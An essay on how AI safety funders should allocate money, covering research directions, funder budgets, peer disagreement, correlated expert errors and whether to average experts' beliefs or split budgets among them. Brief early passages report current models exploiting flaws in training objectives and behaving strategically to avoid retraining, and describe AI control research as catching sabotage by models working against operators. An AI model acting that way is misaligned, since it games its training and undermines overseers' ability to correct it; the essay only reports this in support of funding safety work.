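# Backing One's Own View or Spreading Bets Across Experts: How to Allocate Money for AI Safety Research

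## What does a funder of AI safety research have to decide?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially ones more capable than today's, from doing serious unintended harm. Governments, AI companies and philanthropic foundations all pay for it. Nobody can yet measure how much good a given line of this research does, and informed people disagree about which lines deserve money. Funders of malaria nets mostly avoid these problems. A funder of AI safety research can study the technical questions and act on its own conclusions, follow people who know more, or divide the money among several views.

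The field is broad. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by the group Arb Research, lists dozens of research directions, lines of work that a funder can support as a unit. Five of them show the range:

- Interpretability researchers take a trained model apart and try to work out what its components compute.
- Capability evaluations test whether a model can do particular things, such as help with biological weapons or finish long tasks unaided.
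- AI control starts from the assumption that a model may be working against its operators, and designs procedures for getting useful work out of it while catching sabotage.
- Debate sets AI systems to argue against each other, on the theory that a true claim is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on ideas such as agency and optimisation, which a plan for very powerful systems might later need.

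### Why the value of the research is hard to judge

Much of this work aims at systems that do not exist yet. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, entered the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when researchers had little to experiment on. Experiments are easier now. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, point to current models that exploit flaws in their training objectives and behave strategically to avoid retraining. But a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warned that language models might lose whatever safety properties they have, and noted that companies had already begun to change how they train them.

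Success is also hard to see after the fact. If a catastrophe fails to happen, nobody can tell which grant, if any, prevented it. Singh (2026) writes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious problem remains. So funders rely on intermediate signs. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites MATS, a training programme that began as a student side project with a $250,000 grant in 2019. MATS now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but funders can still only guess how much those people reduce the risk.

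Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. They use the word "alignment" for making an AI system act in line with human intentions, but Grietzer and Jha, whom the 2024 reviewers cite, found six different problems under that word. These include preventing takeover by AI agents, making the reasoning of AI systems intelligible to people, and building agents that learn what humans value. A research direction that is central to one of these problems can be useless for another. For each direction, the same reviewers noted which items on a list of core problems it could help with. For capability evaluations they wrote "none", calling the work a barometer for risk. The list itself reflects a particular view of the field, and the data website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* labels such problems "orthodox" for that reason.

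Some of the disagreement is about whether a research direction helps or harms. One commenter on the 2025 review thought that control research mostly increases the danger, because it makes incidents that could serve as early warnings less likely. One comment is weak evidence, but if the argument is right, a grant for control research could increase the danger as well as waste the money.

### The money and who gives it

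Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic funding, drawing mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (the training and recruitment of people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. For technical AI safety alone, it gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to its chief executive's letter of March 2026. The same letter said that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, so the growth seems to have exceeded the plan.

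Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, lists the other funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table gives the nine largest entries as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Foundation with about a dozen cause areas |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
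| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Adviser to large donors, with funds of its own |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pool of more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | New pooled grant round; Tallinn and Moskovitz contribute |
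| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

The figures for all thirteen funders on the list total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, and Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving exceeds the foundation's own $351 million because Manifund counts every public grant from two funds. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit across all its causes.

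The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain of the large ones. *Resilience in the age of AI* reported that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity as well as AI model safety work on independent testing, industry standards and basic research. By 1 November the Foundation had published no list of the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much more open. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* itemises most of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in 2025, and an outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, assigns about 86% of the money to AI.

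These sums leave out what AI companies spend on making their own models behave. The 2025 review estimated that more than 500 full-time staff did this work. The companies' joint fund for outside researchers is small by comparison. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts it at a little over $10 million since late 2023, including contributions from foundations.

Far more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in 2026. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* then valued the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion. The co-founders have not reserved this money for AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. A fall in AI company valuations would shrink these gifts, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety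 grantmaking*, suspects that existing funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to the same risk.

### Terms for belief and terms for money

In a hypothetical case, a programme officer, the staff member who investigates and recommends grants in one area, is considering $2 million for a laboratory that works on debate. She reads the papers, works through the argument that honest debaters have the advantage, and concludes that the laboratory has a 40% chance of producing a method that AI companies can use. The 40% is her **credence**, the probability a person assigns to a claim. It is also her **inside view**, a judgement a person reaches by working through the technical arguments themselves.

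She then puts the arguments aside and asks what became of earlier proposals of this kind. If about one in ten led to a usable method, her **outside view** is 10%. An outside view rests on how similar cases turned out, or on what informed people think, without settling the technical arguments. Her **all-things-considered view** is what she believes after also giving weight to other people's opinions, and it might be 20%. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, describes a similar shift in his letter. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down. He now treats continued fast progress as the default, partly because people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted events better than he had.

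**Deference** is adopting another person's belief or recommendation because of who holds it. The programme officer defers if she writes down 15% because the most experienced researcher she knows told her 15%. Donors to pooled funds defer about whole sets of grants. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, for example, Longview offers donors of more than $100,000 access to private funds through which its staff support projects. For the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn specified numerically how much he valued deferring to each of twelve evaluators, and kept the right to make final adjustments. Evaluators in the main track recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and pessimistic organisation in the field, while those in a track devoted to freedom recommended $1.561 million. The tracks had different aims, which may explain part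 of the gap.

**Expected value** is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a usable debate method would be worth as much as $30 million of ordinary safety research, and a failed attempt would be worth nothing. On the programme officer's inside view, the grant's expected value is 0.4 × $30 million, or $12 million. On her outside view, it is 0.1 × $30 million, or $3 million. If a rival project that costs the same has an expected value of $5 million, she would fund debate on her inside view and the rival on her outside view.

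**Diversification** means dividing money among several research directions, for whatever reason. For example, the debate laboratory may be able to use only $1.5 million, so that the remaining $500,000 does more good elsewhere. Spreading the money then gives up no expected value. **Hedging** is diversification that gives up some expected value to limit the loss if one's best guess is wrong. The programme officer hedges if the laboratory could use the full $2 million well but she moves $500,000 to a rival from which she expects less, so that she has some results if debate fails.

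Funders use the words more loosely. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving is "spreading our bets" on work that looks good across many possible futures, which is diversification. Coefficient Giving also says that most of its AI teams "hedge across different possible timelines", meaning different dates at which very powerful AI might arrive. It does not say whether it gives up any expected value by doing so, so this may also be diversification rather than hedging.

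### What to believe and how to divide the budget

A funder of AI safety research has two separate decisions to make. The first is what to believe about the research directions, which includes deciding whose judgement to rely on. The second is how to divide its budget given that belief. People often confuse these decisions, as if a funder that trusts itself must back one favourite and a humble funder must spread its money.

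Suppose a donor has $10 million and no technical training. She asks the one researcher whose judgement she trusts, and he tells her that control is the only direction likely to matter. She defers to him completely and gives control the whole sum. Now suppose she had instead spent two years learning the subject and trusted nobody's conclusions above her own. Relying only on her own judgement, she thinks control is the best bet but reckons that the competent control groups can absorb only $6 million, so she splits her money, giving them that amount and the other $4 million to interpretability.

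The largest funder both backs its own view and spreads its bets. Coefficient Giving bets big where it has "high conviction", as with its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The grant equals about 46% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. But it also funds people who contradict one another. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers from groups that Coefficient Giving had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the research institute RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack.

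Expert disagreement affects what a funder should believe, but it doesn't settle whether to spread the money. It might lower the funder's credence in control from 90% to 60%. The funder must still decide whether a direction with a credence of 60% should get all of the budget, 60% of it or some other share.

### The running example

In a simple case, a funder has $100 million and three research directions it could fund, A, B and C. It thinks that exactly one of them will prove useful and that money spent on the other two will achieve nothing. Its credences are 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C.

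The example takes the credences as given, whether they come from the funder's own inside view, an average of several experts' opinions or a single adviser. The funder could put all $100 million into A, divide it in line with its credences ($50 million to A, $30 million to B and $20 million to C) or give a third to each. The credences alone do not settle the choice, which also depends on how much more good $100 million would do than $50 million in the direction that proves useful.

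## How much should a funder trust its own judgement when experts disagree with it?

Suppose the funder in the running example reached its credences of 50%, 30% and 20% by studying the three directions itself, and then learns that most of the researchers it respects prefer B. It could keep its own numbers, adopt theirs or settle somewhere in between. Philosophers have debated this kind of choice for about twenty years under the name "peer disagreement". People who fund and do AI safety research have had a similar debate, with less theory and more discussion of whom to trust.

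### Peer disagreement

Epistemic peers are people who are equally well placed to get a question right. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question if they are equal in virtues such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and have seen the same evidence and arguments. When two peers learn that they have reached opposite conclusions, conciliatory philosophers think each should move towards the other's view. Steadfast philosophers think that at least one of them may sometimes keep their original view, or change it only slightly.

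The main premise of the conciliatory view is that a peer's disagreement is evidence of a mistake. According to Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, Richard Feldman, Hilary Kornblith and David Christensen hold that if someone with the same evidence, training and ability came to the opposite conclusion, that is a sign that one's own grounds are inadequate.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strict version, the equal weight view, with an example about horse races. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch many close finishes and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them were justified in being 70% confident that he was right each time they disagreed, he could eventually conclude that he was the better judge without ever checking a result. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks each friend should be only 50% confident of being right when they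 disagree.

His argument needs a second premise, which Christensen shares: one must rate the other person's reliability without using the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise anyone could rate a peer as less reliable simply for disagreeing. But the rating can take into account the circumstances of the disagreement. In Christensen's example, two friends work out what a modest dinner cost, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend can stay confident, because he would have expected beforehand to be right whenever the other's answer looked insane to him. He loses that reason for confidence if the second friend finds $28 just as insane and the two have been wrong equally often in such disputes.

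Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it lets opinions override the evidence. In one of his cases, the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One person reads it correctly, and the other arrives at 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other 90%. If they average their answers and settle on 80%, the equal weight view counts that as reasonable, even though both misread the evidence. On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, a peer's opinion is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the original evidence.

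Kelly still thinks people should give some weight to disagreement. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to several colleagues, who all independently reject it. Kelly thinks she should now be less confident in the proof, even though it is valid.

The concessions each side makes matter more to a funder than their disagreement. Kelly agrees that a third party who hasn't seen the evidence, and knows only that one well-informed person says 20% and another says 80%, can do no better than 50%. A funder that hasn't worked through the technical arguments is in that position, so even the steadfast view doesn't justify preferring its own hunch. To justify that, the funder would have to study the evidence and read it correctly, and funders that misread the evidence usually don't realise they have.

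Elga's concession leaves the funder freer to trust its own judgement. He points out that people who disagree on one question in real disputes tend to disagree on related ones too. His characters Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, whether humans have souls, and what rights people have. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these related questions, so she does not count Beth as a peer on abortion. If they disagree about almost everything relevant, Ann has no agreed basis for rating Beth's judgement, and the equal weight view does not settle how much weight to give Beth's opinion.

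Disagreements in AI safety are often of this kind. A researcher who favours agent foundations and one who favours control may also disagree about how suddenly dangerous capabilities will arrive, and about whether we can learn much about later models from experiments on current ones. A funder that has taken sides on those questions will trust one researcher more than the other, and on Elga's view it may do so. The funder has a stronger justification if it can judge the researchers on something outside the dispute, such as how accurate their past predictions were. Elga also thinks that his view requires much more deference than most people show.

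### Epistemic modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* makes the strongest case for deference from within this community. He thinks that in virtually all cases people should give their own conviction no more weight than any one peer's, and less when others know more. There is no point in averaging one's own view with that of a far more reliable expert, just as there is no point in averaging the time on a sundial with the time on an atomic clock.

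Lewis argues that people should give their own view no more weight than the view of someone equally good at judging the question. In his example, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only that they are equally good at identifying trees would say 60%, and over thousands of trees he would do better than by favouring either of them. Adam cannot improve on 60% by adding what he noticed about the shape of the leaves, because his 80% already takes that into account and he would be counting it twice. Lewis's rule of thumb is to find the plausible experts on a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they do not.

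The equal weight view runs into trouble when applied to itself. Weatherson observes that it is a philosophical position like any other, and Lewis accepts that only a minority of epistemologists hold views like his. A consistently modest person would therefore give up modesty. Lewis would be modest on every question except whether to be modest, and he admits that this exception is inelegant.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He objects to a general wariness about relying on one's own model of how something works, which is a broader target than Lewis's strong version of modesty. In his view, experts respond to incentives, and where the incentives reward something other than being right, an outsider can sometimes predict that the experts will get a question wrong. He also suspects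 that modesty is popular partly because of self-doubt and anxiety about status.

People who argue for modesty sometimes cite a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities cannot keep disagreeing once both know that they disagree, both know that the other knows it, and so on. So if people who share their starting assumptions keep disagreeing, somebody has made a mistake. But the theorem does not identify who made it, and a funder needs to know that before it changes its mind.

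Yudkowsky's argument is easy to abuse, as he warns in the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*. A sloppy thinker can dismiss physicists' views on the Higgs boson by saying that academia is broken, and will see broken systems everywhere. Yudkowsky adds that people usually learn that a system such as American health care is broken from economists who write about it. In that case, the outsider is siding with one group of experts against another. A reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor thought *Inadequate Equilibria* began with fair complaints about misuse of the outside view but went too far in attacking the outside view itself.

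Lewis has a good question for anyone tempted to overrule experts: "How are you better?" Showing that experts are biased is not enough, because the critic may have the same bias and know less. Lewis has looked at people known for being right against the consensus, and compares them to venture capitalists. He thinks their bold guesses come true more often than chance but less than half the time.

That comparison is less of a problem for a funder than for someone who only wants true beliefs. A funder can back an unpopular direction that it gives a one-in-five chance of working, if success would be worth enough. But it should not raise that estimate to four in five merely because it likes the argument.

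In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is less concerned with how much people defer to others. He thinks they should know where in their own arguments they have done so. He compares these places to uses of the word "sorry" in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user who has not yet proved a step can write "sorry", and Lean will accept the step for now and check the rest.

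The programme officer from the previous section could do this for the debate laboratory. Her case for the grant might depend on honest debaters having an advantage, human judges being able to follow the debates, and AI companies adopting the method. Perhaps she has worked through the first claim herself, accepted the second from a researcher she trusts, and never thought about the third. She can still recommend the grant, but if the researcher changes his mind about human judges, she will know that her own conclusion is less well supported.

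### Choosing which experts to believe

Under Lewis's rule, a funder should find the relevant experts, which is much of the difficulty in AI safety. Lewis notes that most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who know the arguments about God best, are theists. Religious people are more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, people tend to enter AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, and to choose interpretability because they already think it is promising. Their agreement that interpretability matters therefore partly reflects who chose to work on it, and many of them also need grants for that work.

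The funder could ask people outside the speciality, who have less to gain but also know less. Neither group is clearly the better one to ask. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. That person would have needed to understand some of the physics to know that the physicists were the right people to ask.

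So a funder cannot defer well without some technical judgement. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* reaches the same conclusion about forecasts of powerful AI, arguing that mindful deference takes serious thought about the question itself. *Epistemic deference* lists some checks that take less effort, such as closely examining a few randomly chosen parts of an expert's argument, or looking at the expert's bets, predictions and performance in a domain the funder knows well. The funder can also ask when the expert formed the view. A researcher who doubted control until the experiments changed her mind gives the funder more information than one who joined a control group because he already believed in it.

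Experts who learn from one another can also pick up one another's mistakes. In a reply to Shlegeris, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that when a community is systematically wrong about something, people who have spent longer in it will have worse opinions on that subject, and members will not notice because they share the error. Another commenter, David Moss, thought that deferring to senior people had become close to essential for getting jobs and grants in effective altruism, the movement to which many AI safety funders belong. If he was right, funders were treating expert agreement as evidence when their own money had encouraged it.

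### How many independent experts ten experts are worth

The cost of shared error can be worked out exactly in a simple model. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity and are equally accurate. Each expert's error has variance σ² (the average squared error, if the experts are right on average), and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the experts always err together. Then

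variance of the experts' average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

This is because each expert's error can be split into a part that all of them share, with variance rσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the variance of the private part by n, because private errors tend to cancel. The total variance is rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n, which is the same formula rearranged.

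If r is 0, averaging ten experts cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Lewis uses this case to explain why crowds are wise. If r is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55σ² and the typical error to about three quarters, so the ten experts are together as accurate as 1.8 independent ones. The table gives this equivalent number, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), for other cases.

| Correlation r | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
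|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the errors in any two experts' opinions have correlation r, a survey of any size counts as at most 1/r independent opinions, or two when the correlation is 0.5. A funder that treats every expert's opinion as independent will therefore badly overrate a large majority. Elga says that someone who disagrees with 99 peers should let their views outweigh his own, but he specifies that the 99 have assessed the question independently. AI safety researchers who trained together and read the same essays don't meet that condition.

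The same arithmetic gives a funder a reason to do its own study. Suppose the programme officer is as accurate as one expert and her errors are unrelated to theirs. The most accurate combination weights her view and the experts' average in inverse proportion to their variances, σ² and 0.55σ². Her view then gets a weight of 35%, compared with 9% if she and the ten experts were weighted equally. Adding it raises the equivalent number of independent experts from 1.8 to 2.8.

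Even a poor study can help. If her typical error is twice an expert's, her view should still get 12% of the weight, and it raises the equivalent number to 2.07, which is more than any number of additional experts could achieve. David Manheim made the general point in another reply to Shlegeris that when opinions are correlated, outside sources become more valuable even if they are slightly worse on average.

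But this advantage depends on her errors being independent of theirs. If the programme officer is as accurate as the others and her errors have the same 0.5 correlation with theirs, she is in effect an eleventh expert and raises the equivalent number only from 1.82 to 1.83. If her typical error is twice theirs, a correlation of 0.275 with each of them is enough to reduce the best weight on her view to zero, because she would repeat their shared errors and add more of her own.

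These weights can determine which project gets a grant. The programme officer's inside view was that the debate laboratory had a 40% chance of producing a method worth $30 million, and the rival project had an expected value of $5 million. Suppose ten experts put the chance at 15% on average, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| How she treats her own study | Weight on her 40% | Combined credence | Expected value of the debate grant |
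|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 15% | $4.5M |
| Counts it as one head among eleven | 9% | 17% | $5.2M |
| Independent, with twice an expert's typical error | 12% | 18% | $5.4M |
| Independent, and as accurate as an expert | 35% | 24% | $7.2M |

In the other three cases, she would fund the rival if she ignored her own study and debate, though only the last case is comfortable. The calculation treats credences like instrument readings, and in practice she would have to guess her own accuracy and the correlations. Kelly would accept at least the comparison with instruments. He argues that another person's belief is evidence just as the colour of litmus paper is, because both can be reliable signs of something else.

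The funder can make its study more independent by reaching a provisional conclusion before it reads the experts' conclusions, or by hiring someone from outside the field to check a key step. Programme officers who have just left a grantee's laboratory will find it harder to be independent, however capable they are.

### Stating one view and acting on another

If everybody in a field took Lewis's advice and then reported only the result, the advice would stop working. In his example, Adam starts at 80% and Beatrice and Charlie at 40%, so the average is 53%. But if Beatrice first hears Adam's opinion, moves to 60% and reports that, the average of the three reports rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times.

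A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* ran an unpublished simulation of a longer chain, in which people guess a cow's weight one after another and each announces a blend of their own estimate and the average guess so far. The more they defer, the more slowly their average approaches the true weight. If each person after the first gives half the weight to the crowd, the first guess still makes up about 11% of the average after a hundred people, compared with 1% if nobody deferred.

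Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two credences and say which one they are reporting. The first is their credence "by my lights", or inside view, which others can average without counting anyone's opinion twice. The second is their all-things-considered view, which is the better guide to their own decisions. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theory of monetary policy as a "worker ant" in his profession but says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy.

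Reporting inside views also keeps new arguments coming. If everyone waited for a consensus and then joined it, nobody would do the work that a sound consensus depends on. Elga mentions this free-rider problem in a note. Shlegeris worries that people who only defer get no practice at thinking for themselves and may never learn the arguments that persuaded the experts.

When a funder asks for advice, it can collect each expert's inside view separately, as Kelly's mathematician did with her colleagues, and ask which parts came from other people. It should avoid revealing its own opinion first, especially to anyone who hopes for a grant. In her memo, the programme officer should report both that the debate laboratory has a 40% chance on her own reading of the arguments and that it has a 24% chance after she allows for the experts' views. If she wrote only 24%, a colleague who had consulted the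 same ten experts would count their views twice.

Researchers may find it harder than funders to keep two separate estimates of an idea's chance of success. Lewis suspects that many people cannot spend years on an idea they expect to fail, and that some of the best scientists may have to be overconfident. He suggests that such people explore ideas while better-calibrated people assess what they find. A funder can then pay for the work of a researcher who is 90% sure of success, even if the funder puts the chance at 20%.

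## Should a funder average the experts' beliefs or give each expert a share of the budget?

A funder that has collected each expert's inside view separately can average the experts' credences and then look for the best way to spend the money. Or it can ask each expert how they would spend the money and give each recommendation a share of the budget. Both methods give every expert some influence, but they can lead to funding entirely different projects.

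### Averaging beliefs and dividing the budget

To average beliefs, a funder would:

1. Give each expert a weight according to how accurate it thinks they are, with the weights adding up to 100%.
2. Multiply each expert's credence in a claim by that expert's weight, and add up the results.
3. Choose the budget with the highest expected value, using the combined credences.

To divide the budget, it would:

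1. Give each expert a weight according to how useful it thinks their advice is.
2. Ask each expert how they would spend the money.
3. Give each expert's recommendation a share of the money equal to that expert's weight.

In the running example, the funder has $100 million and credences of 50%, 30% and 20% that A, B and C, respectively, is the one useful direction. Suppose these are equally weighted averages of three experts' credences. Suppose also that there are no diminishing returns, so $100 million in the useful direction does exactly twice as much good as $50 million.

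| | A | B | C | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | B |
| Expert 2 | 45% | 5% | 50% | C |
| Expert 3 | 60% | 35% | 5% | A |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 20% | A |

If the funder averages beliefs, it gives all $100 million to A. If it divides the budget, it gives $33.3 million to each direction.

All three experts would prefer giving everything to A over dividing the money. If the budget is divided, the useful direction gets $33.3 million, whichever it is. If A gets the full $100 million, Experts 1 and 2 each see a 45% chance that the money goes to the useful direction, so they expect $45 million to reach it on average, and Expert 3 expects $60 million. A is the first choice of only one expert but a close second for the other two, and dividing the budget takes no account of second choices.

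The two procedures also give different results when the funder loses confidence in an expert. Suppose it decides that Expert 3 is unreliable and ignores him. The averages become 45% for A and 27.5% each for B and C. A funder that averages beliefs therefore still gives everything to A, even though neither remaining expert recommends it. A funder that divides the budget gives $50 million each to B and C and nothing to A.

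With diminishing returns, averaging beliefs could also lead to a mixed budget, though usually not the same one.

### The argument over Yudkowsky's forecasts

In 2022, people in AI safety argued about these procedures because they disagreed about one expert, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had publicly put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at close to 100%. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky about AI risk, because his record of forecasting technology was mixed at best. For example, Yudkowsky had once predicted near-term extinction from nanotechnology, and had thought his team could build artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI) before 2010.

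Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had developed many of the original arguments about AI risk and had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone. But he thought that Yudkowsky's poor record at least cancelled out these advantages, and that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported that overall claim. He had used the first examples that came to mind and called them cherry-picked, so they do not show how often Yudkowsky was right. He still thought they showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also denied that pioneers are always the best judges of their own ideas. A pioneer may be attached to a theory, or may have reached it early only by being too confident.

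Richard Ngo replied in the comments that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground. He thought many researchers have clean records because they have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that people should allow for it. But he thought they should still defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, because the main use of deference is to find out which arguments to take seriously. He added that Garfinkel's method favours people who report their all-things-considered views, because someone who states an inside view in public will look wrong more often, even if others learn more from it.

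Garfinkel answered that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He thought the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AI safety team, made the same point with the example of a funder deciding whether to move nearly all its biosecurity money to AI. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at roughly 99.99%. If that is right, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah thought, biosecurity work keeps more than half its value. The funder's estimate of that work's value could therefore differ by a factor of 5,000 or more, depending on whom it believes.

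Ngo objected that the funder would be adopting only part of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that money could do very little about the danger from AI, which is a reason not to move the biosecurity money. A funder that took its estimate of the danger from Yudkowsky and its estimate of what grants can achieve from someone more optimistic would have a plan that neither of them believed in. Ngo concluded that people should defer to whole worldviews, and that deferring question by question is incoherent.

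Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, gives a simpler example about applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One adviser thinks the applicant will probably get in but regret going. Another thinks the applicant will almost certainly be rejected but would love the place. Suppose the first adviser gives a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of liking it, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Each adviser then believes there is a 9% chance that the applicant gets in and likes it. But if the applicant averages the advisers' answers to each question, both chances become 50%, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives a 25% chance of a good outcome, nearly three times what either adviser believes.

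The programme officer considering the debate laboratory could make the same mistake. One expert might expect the laboratory to find a method that no company will use, while another expects companies to welcome any method but doubts that the laboratory will find one. She can avoid the mistake by asking each expert for the chance that the laboratory finds a method and companies use it, then averaging the answers. Ngo accepts that this is less naive, but he thinks most people who defer to experts average claim by claim. The example counts only against that practice, so he needs other arguments against averaging the experts' estimates of the combined chance.

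Ngo and Shah also disagreed about how much an expert's weight matters. One of Shah's examples was an organisation dedicated to solving Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could get more done. Ngo replied that its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. Ngo gave those claims a 10% chance and supposed that Yudkowsky gave them 90%. If a funder halves the 90% to allow for overconfidence and gives Yudkowsky 30% of the weight and Ngo 70%, the combined probability is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%, only about twice Ngo's own figure.

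Shah thought this was the wrong way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the supporters of deworming charities are right, and another is 50% sure. On Ngo's reasoning, their estimates of what deworming is worth could differ only by a factor of 1.4. But people who disagree about a charity often disagree about how much good it does if it works, and those estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred. Shah was right, so a funder needs to ask experts both how likely a grant is to succeed and how much good it would do if it did.

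### Bargaining between worldviews

For Ngo, a worldview can be a scientific paradigm, a moral theory or one person's way of seeing things, as long as one can work out what it implies without consulting any other worldview. He thinks people who lack the time or knowledge to merge several worldviews into one should combine the recommendations that follow from each. He calls this the policy approach, and calls averaging beliefs the epistemic approach.

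One of Ngo's reasons is that the experts with the most accurate beliefs may not give the best advice. Someone who never believed extreme claims would be right far more often than wrong, but could miss the best opportunities, which tend to come from extreme claims that turn out to be true. An overconfident expert can forecast poorly and still give good advice, because correcting the overconfidence might not change how the expert ranks the options. Ngo would therefore reward past predictions more for being novel and pointing in the right direction than for being precisely calibrated.

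His other main reason is that worldviews may have no common unit. Someone who wants to change culture and someone who wants technical research may struggle to measure their results on one scale. If they also have different values, a shared scale may not exist. Multiplying one person's utilities by 1,000 leaves their choices unchanged but gives them far more influence over a sum of everyone's utilities.

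Ngo suggests picturing a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to the worldview's weight. Delegates can spread their votes over possible policies, and the chance of adopting a policy is proportional to the votes it receives. They can also trade. A delegate who cares mostly about control research could concede on fellowships in exchange for support on control, and both sides would get more of what they value. When the disagreement is about spending, each delegate can take a share of the budget.

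In the numerical example, the delegates for Experts 1, 2 and 3 all expect more from giving the whole budget to A than from splitting it three ways, so they could bargain and agree to fund only A. With this trading included, Ngo's procedure gives the same result here as averaging beliefs. A funder that gives each expert a share but doesn't let them negotiate loses this benefit.

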